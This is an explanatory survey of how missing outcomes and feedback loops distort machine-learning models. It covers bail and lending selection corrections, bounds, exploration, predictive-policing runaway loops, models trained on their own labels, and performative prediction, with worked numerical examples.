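If a court assigns judges almost at random, researchers can use differences in the judges' leniency instead of some of these assumptions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses these differences to estimate average misconduct risk by race in New York City. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of release decisions.

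Like Angelova and colleagues, the three economists extrapolated the trend in misconduct across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent. The same method can be applied to the two loan officers. The strict officer approved 50 per cent of applicants, and 14 per cent of those borrowers defaulted. The lenient officer approved 90 per cent, and 19.1 per cent of those borrowers defaulted. A straight line through these two points gives a default rate of 20.4 per cent if the bank lent to everyone, close to the true rate of 20 per cent.

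In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, the same three economists use this approach to train a predictive model. The best linear prediction of misconduct has the weights

β = (average of XXᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of XY*),

and both averages cover all defendants. The court has everyone's features, so the first is easy to calculate. The second involves outcomes that are missing for jailed defendants. For prior felony convictions, for example, it is the share of defendants who have one and would commit misconduct if released. The economists calculate each such average among the defendants each judge released, and extend the trend to a judge who releases everybody.

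New York's judges released 72 per cent of defendants overall, and some released 85 per cent or more, so the trend doesn't have to extend far. Correcting for selection reduced the 12-feature model's average squared error from 0.24 to 0.21, or by about 12.5 per cent. The economists calculated this error from the same extrapolated averages, so the reduction is not an independent test of the correction, but they got similar results with other ways of extending the trend.

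Correcting for selection improved the model's predictions but hardly changed the racial gap in its risk scores. The conventional model's scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. To remove the gap, the economists adjusted each feature by the average racial difference among people with the same potential for misconduct. They could estimate those differences only because they had already corrected for selection. The adjusted model's error was still 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional model's.

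The approach fails if the people whom every judge jails do not follow the trend. If all the applicants refused by the lenient loan officer were certain to default, the true default rate would be 27.2 per cent, well above the 20.4 per cent estimated from the line. Like other studies based on leniency, the approach also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

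When none of these assumptions is convincing, an analyst can report a range. Rambachan and colleagues start from an identity that is always true:

P(Y* = 1 | X) = m(X) + [1 − e(X)] × δ(X).

Here m(X) is the true default rate among accepted applicants, and δ(X) is the refused applicants' default rate minus the accepted applicants' rate. In the loan example, the refused applicants' rate is 26 per cent, so δ is 12 percentage points and the overall rate is 14 + 0.5 × 12 = 20 per cent. The bank can calculate everything except δ. Assuming that outcomes are missing at random sets δ to zero. Without any assumption, the refused applicants' default rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

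Analysts can make an intermediate assumption by limiting the ratio of refused applicants' default rate to that of accepted applicants. If refused applicants are at least as likely to default as accepted ones but no more than twice as likely, the overall rate is between 14 and 21 per cent, which includes the true rate of 20 per cent. If the maximum ratio is 1.5, the range is 14 to 17.5 per cent, too low to include the true rate. Analysts cannot tell from the records which limit is right, but they may find grounds for one in related outcomes, such as defaults on other loans, or in differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* shows that the most lenient decision-maker gives the tightest lower bound, because fewer outcomes are missing.

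Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to loans, and 2.0 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. On funded loans, a standard credit score had an average squared error of 0.143. If unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default, the score's error across all applications would be between 0.138 and 0.182. These errors look high, since predicting zero risk for everybody would give an error of about 0.02, so the width of the range is more informative than its level.

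The choice of limit also affects who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious credit score from the upper limit on each applicant's risk, again with a maximum ratio of two. If the bank funded the lowest-risk third of applications, switching from the standard score to the cautious one would change the decision on 10.1 per cent of all applications.

Bounds can show how strong the effect of unobserved factors would have to be to overturn a finding. The standard score's error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with above-median incomes. For this gap to disappear across all applications, unfunded applicants would have to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. A bank that knows its lending process can judge whether that is plausible.

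The Australian analysis assumes that unfunded applicants are never safer than funded ones with the same features. This is questionable because some loans went unfunded when the applicant turned the bank down, perhaps for a better offer elsewhere. Those applicants may be safer than their files suggest, in which case the true risk could be below the lower limit.

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a different algorithm would be fairer without being less accurate, which can matter in American discrimination cases. Liu and colleagues (2026) study algorithmic frontiers, the sets of algorithms that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. They measure each algorithm by its accuracy for two groups and the fairness gap between them. Any assumption about the missing outcomes affects these measurements for both the existing algorithm and its alternatives, so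 the comparison has to use the same assumption for all of them.

Sometimes an algorithm can clearly be improved even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 applicants of type A and 100 of type B, and the bank lent to 90 of each type. In each group, 10 type A borrowers and 60 type B borrowers defaulted. An algorithm that predicts default for type A and repayment for type B makes between 140 and 160 errors per group, depending on the 20 missing outcomes. Swapping the predictions reduces this to between 40 and 60 and leaves the share of predicted defaults unchanged in both groups. Liu and colleagues give a general test for such cases, using classification errors to measure accuracy and equal decision rates to measure fairness. When no possible set of missing outcomes would put the existing algorithm on the frontier, they construct a single alternative that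 is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They can estimate the frontier itself exactly if outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap. The work doesn't yet include applications to real data.

### Accepting some cases to learn from them

A bank can also obtain the missing outcomes through exploration, which means lending to some people it would normally refuse. Without exploration, a bank that wrongly believes recently bankrupt applicants are bad risks will refuse them all and never discover its mistake. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) summarises a result from Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), who found that if the existing policy always makes the same decision for the same kind of applicant, every later policy trained on its data may remain worse than the best one. They also found that developers can learn the best policy if the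 existing one gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan.

Kilbertus and colleagues judge only the final policy, while Wei also counts the cost of learning. Wei assumes the bank cannot tell applicants apart and doesn't know what share of them would repay. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and a refusal earns nothing, so lending is profitable on average if the share who repay is above c. Suppose c is 0.8 and the bank thinks the share who repay is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the next loan has an expected loss of 0.1. Twenty loans would cost about 2 on average and usually reveal whether the share is 0.9 or 0.5. If it is 0.9, the next 1,000 loans earn about 100, so the experiment is worth its cost.

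Wei calculates the best policy by working backwards from a bank that already knows the true share. If the bank has seen n outcomes and a share p repaid, the value of its position is

V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ[pV(n + 1, p⁺) + (1 − p)V(n + 1, p⁻)]},

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the updated shares after another repayment or default. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later profits count for less. The bank should lend as long as the second term in the braces is positive. Because a loan also provides information, it can be worth making even when p is somewhat below c. The best policy is therefore lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. In Wei's example with c = 0.8 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the value after 100 outcomes is already close to its value with perfect knowledge.

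Under this policy, the bank can still make a permanent mistake. If the first few borrowers happen to default, it may stop lending and then get no more outcomes that could correct the mistake. Wei finds that a bank that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should instead always keep some chance of lending, because any finite cost of learning becomes negligible. Real lenders are somewhere between these two cases. They also have to keep making decisions during the months or years it takes to learn outcomes, whereas Wei's bank learns each result before the next applicant arrives.

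A simpler design is to approve a random sample of refused applicants. Suppose the strict loan officer's bank earns £200 on each repaid loan and loses £800 on each default. His 500 loans earn £30,000. A model trained on them predicts a 14 per cent default rate for everyone, so the bank expects to earn £60,000 by lending to all 1,000 applicants. In fact, 200 would default and the bank would only break even. If the bank first lent to a random 100 of the 500 people he refused, about 26 would default and it would lose about £6,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the refused applicants' default rate would then run from about 17 to 35 per cent, which would show that 14 per cent was probably too low.

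The random draw prevents bias from unobservables because chance decides which refused applicants get loans. The bank also knows the propensities exactly. Each loan the officer approved counts once and each trial loan counts five times, which gives 70 + 5 × 26 = 200 defaults, the correct total. The trial must use the bank's normal terms, since a smaller loan or a higher interest rate could itself change the chance of default. A bank can save money by testing only applicants just below its cutoff, but it will learn nothing directly about applicants further below it.

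Approving people who are very likely to default can harm them as well as cost the bank money, because a default may damage their credit record. Refusing to explore also does harm, because people whom the bank has misjudged will go on being refused. Wei sets the cost of refusal to zero, since nobody observes what a refused applicant would have done, and so leaves out this harm. There is a reasonable case for small loans that applicants understand and want, with a limit on total losses and a rule for stopping early.

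Randomising is much harder to justify when other people could get hurt. If a court released a random sample of the defendants judges would jail, it would learn how they behave, but the potential victims of any crimes would not have agreed to take part. In medicine, patients can consent to a trial, though doctors still need to be unsure which treatment is better before withholding one. At a child abuse hotline, a random home visit puts a burden on a family but might also protect a child. In each setting, outcomes appear only after one of the two decisions, such as release rather than jail, so the case for randomising depends on the harm that decision can do.

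Organisations can combine these methods. A bank might use weighting above its cutoff, where it has plenty of loans, and run a small random trial below it.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | Overlap, and outcomes missing at random given X | Features and decisions for all cases, outcomes for accepted ones | Bias from unobservables; high variance when propensities are small |
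| Doubly robust estimation | As for weighting, but only one of the two models has to be right | As for weighting | Bias from unobservables; somewhat lower variance |
| Filling in labels where experts agree | Experts who agree are right | Decisions for all cases, preferably with each expert's identity | Experts' shared mistakes and biases |
| Domain constraints | A correct disease rate, a feature that affects testing only through risk, and suitable equations | Features and testing decisions for all patients, test results, outside statistics | Bias from a wrong disease rate or unsuitable equations |
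| Differences between decision-makers | Near-random assignment, no other effect on outcomes, and a trend that continues | The identity of each decision-maker, including some very lenient ones | Error in extending the trend |
| Bounds | A limit on how far refused and accepted cases differ | As for weighting, plus grounds for the limit | A wide range, or one that misses the truth |
| Exploration | Random selection, normal terms and a stable population | New outcomes from randomly accepted cases | Sampling error; no direct evidence on cases left out of the trial |

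## How retraining can amplify a selection error

Retraining can make an error grow when the model's decisions determine how many records each kind of case adds to the data. Otherwise, an error may simply repeat, as when a bank refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy year after year. Researchers have studied such growth closely in predictive policing, where police departments use records of past crime to decide where to patrol. Officers on patrol discover crimes, and those discoveries go into the data for the next forecast. This loop can distort the forecasts even if patrols don't affect how much crime takes place.

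### Two districts and one patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the process as an urn of balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, coloured by district, A or B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. A district with 60 per cent of the records therefore has a 60 per cent chance of the next patrol, and only the district the officer visits can gain a record.

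Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but the department starts with 6 records from A and 4 from B. The officer has a 60 per cent chance of going to A. If he finds a crime there, the count becomes 7 to 4 and the chance rises to 64 per cent. Another discovery in A raises it to 67 per cent, and a subsequent one in B lowers it to 62 per cent.

Averaged over every possible sequence, A's share stays at 60 per cent, so the loop preserves the original error. In any single run, the share drifts at first and then settles, because each new record changes the proportions less than the one before. Its long-run value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. With 6 and 4 starting records, A's share has a 95 per cent chance of ending up between 30 and 86 per cent. With 600 and 400, the range is 57 to 63 per cent, so a department with a longer history is more likely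 to stay close to the wrong split.

If the true crime rates differ at all, the long-run result is more extreme. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give B 52.4 per cent of them. In the urn model, B's share instead approaches 100 per cent.

To see why, suppose the department makes 1,000 patrols at a time and allocates each batch using only the discoveries from the previous one. The table gives the expected numbers when the first batch is split evenly.

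| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Discoveries in A | Discoveries in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

The first retraining gives B the right share of patrols. The second gives B too large a share, because the department treats all of B's additional discoveries as evidence of more crime, even though some of them result from the additional patrols.

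The urn never discards a record, so it changes far more slowly. If each district starts with 100 records and we ignore chance, B's share would reach two-thirds only after about 300,000 discoveries, or nearly 3 million patrols. The long-run result is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen in a real department within a few years, unless its system discards old records.

PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime much as seismologists forecast aftershocks, gives recent crimes more weight. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball in their urn model a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. They used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day for the two districts of Oakland, California, with the most police records. Within the 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the district with more crime, which would have received 56.7 per cent of them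 if patrols had been proportional to crime.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come in from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both match the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, which is still about 3 percentage points too high.

### Correcting for the number of patrols

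Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the discoveries from districts that police visit more often. If A gets 90 per cent of patrols, the department discards each discovery from A with a probability of 90 per cent and each discovery from B with a probability of 10 per cent. With 1,000 patrols and the crime rates above, officers make 90 discoveries in A and 11 in B. The department keeps an average of 9 from A and 9.9 from B, a ratio of 10 to 11, which is the same as the ratio of their crime rates.

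This correction is a form of inverse-propensity weighting. The department could instead keep every discovery and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B. Residents' reports need no such correction because they don't depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's algorithm. Its forecasts varied wildly between runs without the correction. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio.

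The correction needs overlap, so it can't help a department that always patrols the district with the most records. It also assumes that discoveries per patrol reflect the true crime rate. If officers in A make arrests for offences that officers in B ignore, the corrected data will still show more crime in A.

### Oakland and deployed systems

Lum and Isaac (2016) published the best-known simulation of this loop in *To predict and serve?*. They compared Oakland's police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups'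 estimated drug use was similar.

That result involves no feedback, because the patrols in the simulation added nothing to the records. *To predict and serve?* then adds a feedback loop by assuming that police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Under that assumption, the algorithm predicted an ever larger gap between the targeted areas and the rest of the city. Because the 20 per cent is assumed, the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to extra recorded crime but not how much extra crime real patrols would record.

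Oakland's police decided against predictive policing, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that PredPol leaves out arrests and drug offences. The non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replied to such objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). The reply explains that the Oakland data included crime reports as well as arrests, and argues that residents' reports are also uneven across a city. It also points out that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. This is right about the mechanism, but the urn model shows that the loop would be much weaker in a system that relied mainly on residents' reports.

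There is little evidence from deployed systems. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 police agencies. Neighbourhoods with more predictions tended to have more Black and Latino residents. In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had more arrests per person than the jurisdiction as a whole. These findings suggest that the software reproduced existing patterns of policing, but they don't show that retraining made those patterns stronger.

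The loop also requires officers to act on the predictions, which they may often have ignored. In those 11 departments, arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. Officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, responded to fewer than 2 per cent of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete.

PredPol's founders ran a trial in Los Angeles and found similar arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose the areas to patrol. Analysts who rely on the same crime records could create the same loop, so this comparison would not reveal it. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) note that the trial also did not examine how patrols became concentrated over time.

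Their own simulation runs for 300 days on real crime records from Baltimore and compares PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. Both approaches created feedback loops, but a hot-spot method with a year of crime history generally changed more slowly than PredPol or a method with only a month. With records of all types of crime, some methods drifted towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the city's data, and results from Oakland may not apply elsewhere.

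### Models that learn from their own labels

A model can also distort its training data by supplying the labels itself. Suppose people use a model to tag their photos and post them online, and developers later train the next version on those tagged photos. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) study this process in *Data Feedback Loops*. In each round, the training set gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the developers train a new model on everything collected so far. The kinds of photos people take stay the same.

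In the main example, some photos of female healthcare workers don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, and 67 per cent of the labels in the training set are "nurse". The most accurate model would label every such woman a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next training set, the share of nurses rises to 83 per cent. A model that samples labels in the proportions it has learned would label 67 per cent of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor", so the share would stay the same. However, its labels would be right only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a model that always chooses "nurse".

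Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias in a model's outputs stays within some small amount δ of the bias in its training data. If δ doesn't grow as the data set gets larger, then however many rounds there are,

bias added by the loop ≤ δ × (m + k)/m.

With four model labels for every human label, the limit is 5δ. If each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by 1 percentage point, then in the long run the model's bias is 5 points too high and the training data's is 4 points too high. New data then leave the training data's average unchanged, because four-fifths of the new labels are 5 points too high and one-fifth are correct, which also averages to 4 points. If nobody adds human labels, m is zero and there is no limit.

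Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. The first used synthetic images of animals and vehicles, and half of the images showed dogs. Even when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds. Its overall accuracy improved because the training set was growing. This classifier always output its most probable label, but models that fit their training data very closely can reproduce the mix of labels among similar images, much as if they were sampling labels at random from that mix.

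The loop was much less stable when a model had to label the gender of people in photos of activities such as cooking. In categories with a female majority, 70 per cent of the people were female, but the first model labelled about 90 per cent as female. After 16 rounds of retraining, this share rose to 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of the labels, and to 95 per cent when it supplied half. In categories with a male majority, the bias towards male labels grew.

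The third task was to complete sentences with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One version sampled each word from the most probable options, and the other used beam search, which looks for the single most probable continuation. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The rise under beam search exceeded the limit the researchers had calculated from the first model's error. Beam search doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold.

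Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model made it behave more like a sampler and cut the final number of quotation marks to 0.8. However, its text became less coherent, and the share of that text memorised from the training data rose from 11 to 25 per cent.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests that when developers repeatedly train a language model on its own outputs, the model's traits usually stay the same or fade. Amplification was rare enough that changing the random seed generally removed it, and it tended to occur alongside a collapse into repetitive text.

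### Errors that enter medical records

In medicine, a model's mistake can become the recorded outcome. Suppose a model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient is dying. If doctors then switch the patient to palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct in the record. Here the prediction changes the true outcome, but if doctors copy a model's false diagnosis into a patient's file, that error will also look correct in the training data.

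Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die if the model had no influence. The model flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. If all 180 false alarms become recorded deaths, the records will contain 280 deaths. All 250 alarms will then appear correct, though only 70 were, and the model will appear to have caught 89 per cent of deaths instead of 70 per cent. Checking the model against these records would make it look better than it is, and retraining on them would lead the next model to repeat the false alarms.

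In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this with about 31,000 intensive care records, retraining a model each year until 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the label. When the first model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of survivors, deep neural networks deteriorated much faster than simple logistic regression because they could fit the false labels more closely. The alarm threshold that looked best at the start produced 19 per cent false alarms, but a stricter one with 9 per cent gave better predictions in later years.

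Correcting a random half of the false labels helped more than halving the number of false alarms by raising the threshold. Random corrections leave some true outcomes for every kind of patient the model flags, whereas a higher threshold removes only the borderline alarms. In a separate test on income data, frequent retraining did much more damage when developers discarded old records than when they kept them.

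The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to build later training sets without any patient the model had flagged. More elaborate methods for finding the false labels did no better than chance on a credit dataset. Leaving out flagged patients also creates selective labels, but the simulation began with clean records that included high-risk patients.

The damage may be smaller in practice. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient may be deteriorating. Its alerts can prevent the outcome they predict, so correct alerts may look like false alarms. From simulations guided by a review of 100 alerts, they estimated that each retraining would reduce the model's ranking accuracy by less than 2 per cent, though the losses would add up.

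Models that write medical notes can degrade much faster if they learn only from their own text. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 216,307 radiology reports, then trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and none of the sampled reports mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. Taori and Hashimoto's limit doesn't apply here because the later generations received no new human data. Mixing in real reports and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety.

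### When an error grows, persists or shrinks

What happens to an error depends on how much of it passes from one model to the next, and on how much new error each round adds:

next error = g × current error + new error.

If g is below 1, the error settles at the new error from each round divided by 1 − g. The value of g is lower when the data includes labels that arrive regardless of the model's decisions, such as residents' crime reports, labels written by people and outcomes from randomly approved loans. In Taori and Hashimoto's example with 80 per cent model labels, g for the training data approaches 0.8, so the error can grow to five times the new error from each round.

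If g is 1, an existing error persists and any new error accumulates. The two districts with equal crime rates keep their original imbalance on average. When the rates differ, each round in the table multiplies the odds of a patrol in B by 1.1. Weighting discoveries by the inverse of the patrol rate brings g close to zero, because the next forecast no longer depends on where officers went.

If each retraining multiplies the error by a factor g greater than 1, even a small error grows. This can happen when a rule sends every patrol to the district with the most records, since a district with 51 per cent of the records then gets all the patrols. Keeping old records in the training data slows the growth if they are accurate, but slows the correction if they are biased.

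A bank that underestimates applicants' risk lends to them, sees the defaults and can raise its estimate at the next retraining. If it overestimates their risk, it rejects them and gets no repayment data to correct the error. In the intensive care simulation, overestimating a patient's risk is worse, because the false alarm adds a record that appears to confirm the overestimate.

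## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

A prediction can come true, or fail to, because people acted on it. When a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea from Morgenstern to machine learning in their survey *Performative Prediction*.

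In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose an app forecasts the share of drivers who will use a bridge, and the actual share is 80 per cent minus 0.6 times the forecast. If the app forecasts 80 per cent, only 32 per cent use the bridge, but if it forecasts 50 per cent, exactly 50 per cent do. An accurate forecast of a share always exists if the share responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps.

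A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and every available model may make some errors. Developers therefore need to know which model performs best once people have responded to it, and whether retraining will produce that model.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out the standard theory in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case z, its performative risk is

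PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. Retraining ignores their effect on the data. It takes the cases produced by the current model, θₜ, and finds the model that fits them best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

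Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin is one of two types, x = 1 or x = −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the coins' own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Real coins don't respond to predictions, but a student who hears that she will probably pass an exam might work harder.

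Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. If the model starts with θ = 0, it predicts 50 per cent for every coin, and coins of type 1 land heads 70 per cent of the time. Retraining on those results gives θ = 0.2, a prediction of 70 per cent, which raises the true rate to 74 per cent. The next two rounds give θ = 0.24 and 0.248, and θ tends to 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model is stable because its prediction of 75 per cent matches the true rate. The optimal model has θ = 0.333.

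| Model | θ | Predicted heads, type 1 | Actual heads, type 1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ignoring the effect | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is less accurate about the chance of heads than the stable one. It wins because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. If coins land heads with probability p, the average squared error is

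p(1 − p) + (p − prediction)².

The term p(1 − p) is the error that would remain even with the correct probability, and it shrinks as p moves away from 50 per cent. For the stable model it is 0.1875, and the other term is zero. For the optimal model it is 0.179, and the other term, which comes from the exaggeration, is only 0.004.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is well behaved. Their theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd, measured by the average distance one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed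 amount, γ, as the parameters change. It must also be β-smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters. If ε is below γ/β, then after each retraining

distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ) × previous distance.

If two models differ by d, deploying one instead of the other moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves by at least γ, this change can move the best-fitting model by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together whenever βε/γ is below 1, so repeated retraining must approach a single stable model.

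In the coin example the factor is 0.2, so the distance from the stable model falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 over three rounds of retraining. The factor plays the same role as g, the share of an error that passes from one model to the next. With a factor of 0.9, cutting the distance to a thousandth of its starting value would take 66 rounds, or 66 years for a bank that retrains once a year.

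Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions does not hold. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and every outcome y equals ε times the current θ. This loss has no curvature in θ. If the current θ is positive, the outcomes are positive too, so retraining minimizes the loss by setting θ to −1. The outcomes then turn negative, and the next retraining sets θ to 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Adding a penalty on large values of θ gives the loss some curvature and can restore convergence.

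Convergence can also fail when people act on a cutoff. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can follow up with them. Suppose a hospital follows up with patients whose predicted risk is at least 20 per cent. Of patients with a certain record, 30 per cent return without follow-up and 15 per cent return with it. A model trained on data from before the follow-ups predicts 30 per cent, so the hospital follows up and 15 per cent return. Retrained on those results, the model predicts 15 per cent, so the hospital stops following up and 30 per cent return. The predictions keep alternating because no prediction equals the return rate it leads to.

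Perdomo and colleagues give the simplest case of this kind, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining therefore alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The optimal prediction is one half, which always has a squared error of 0.25, while the alternating predictions always have an error of 1.

### Stable models with poor results

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L bounds how quickly the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to make stability a good substitute for optimality, and that a stable model can even be the worst one available.

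In a simple version of their example, θ can be anything from −10 to 10, every case z equals 0.7θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, which can be negative (lower is better). Retraining multiplies θ by 0.7, so a model that starts at 10 moves to 7, then 4.9, and approaches 0. Each retrained model has a lower loss than the previous model on the previous model's data, but a higher loss than the previous model once deployed. The performative risk, −0.2θ², therefore rises from −20 to −9.8, then −4.8, and approaches 0, its highest possible value.

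The example meets all the conditions for convergence, since β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.7. Miller and colleagues find that a stricter limit is needed to guarantee that the performative risk is convex, so that a search can reach its minimum by moving steadily downhill. Sensitivity must be at most γ/2β, half the limit for retraining, and the data must also respond to blends of two models in a regular way. For some simple kinds of response, though, the risk is convex no matter how strong the effect is.

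Stability may also fail to distinguish between models. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the average outcome always matches the prediction, so every model is stable. They compare this with telling a student that she is unlikely to do well in an exam, which may discourage her from studying. Her poor result would then appear to confirm the prediction, but a more hopeful prediction might also have been confirmed.

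### Neural networks and mixtures of models

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which rules out neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by working with predictions instead of parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when the prediction depends on the network's parameters in complicated ways. People also generally respond to a prediction, whatever parameters produced it.

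In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter assumption about the data, which is that changing the model may make some kinds of case more or less common but can't create a kind that was previously impossible. They show that the theorem can't drop this assumption by simply returning to the original measure of distance, because retraining could then alternate for ever. For a class of networks that can't represent every blend of two predictions, the theorem guarantees only that retraining gets close to a stable model.

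Mofakhami and colleagues tested the method on real credit records with simulated responses. Applicants the model rated as risky were more likely to replace some easily changed features, such as their number of credit lines, with those of another random applicant. A small network converged at the two settings where the theory guaranteed convergence. They suggest that the network learned to rely less on the features people could easily change.

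*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the assumptions about people's responses by allowing a mixture of models, where the decision-maker picks one of several models at random for each case. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

Farina and Perdomo's proof relies on regret, which is an algorithm's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round falls to zero whatever data it receives. They show that choosing at random among the T models produced by such an algorithm is stable to within the algorithm's average regret.

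Regret compares losses on the cases that occurred, while stability compares average losses over all the cases each model could produce. The two differ only by chance, and the differences average out to zero because the algorithm chooses each model before the next case arrives.

Ordinary retraining has no regret if the loss is strongly convex and developers train on all past data instead of only the latest round. In the hospital example, suppose each round adds the same number of patients to the old records. The first five predictions are then 30, 22.5, 20, 18.75 and 21 per cent, and the predictions settle around the 20 per cent cutoff. The hospital follows up in about two-thirds of the rounds, and 20 per cent of patients return on average, so no fixed prediction would have fitted the data much better.

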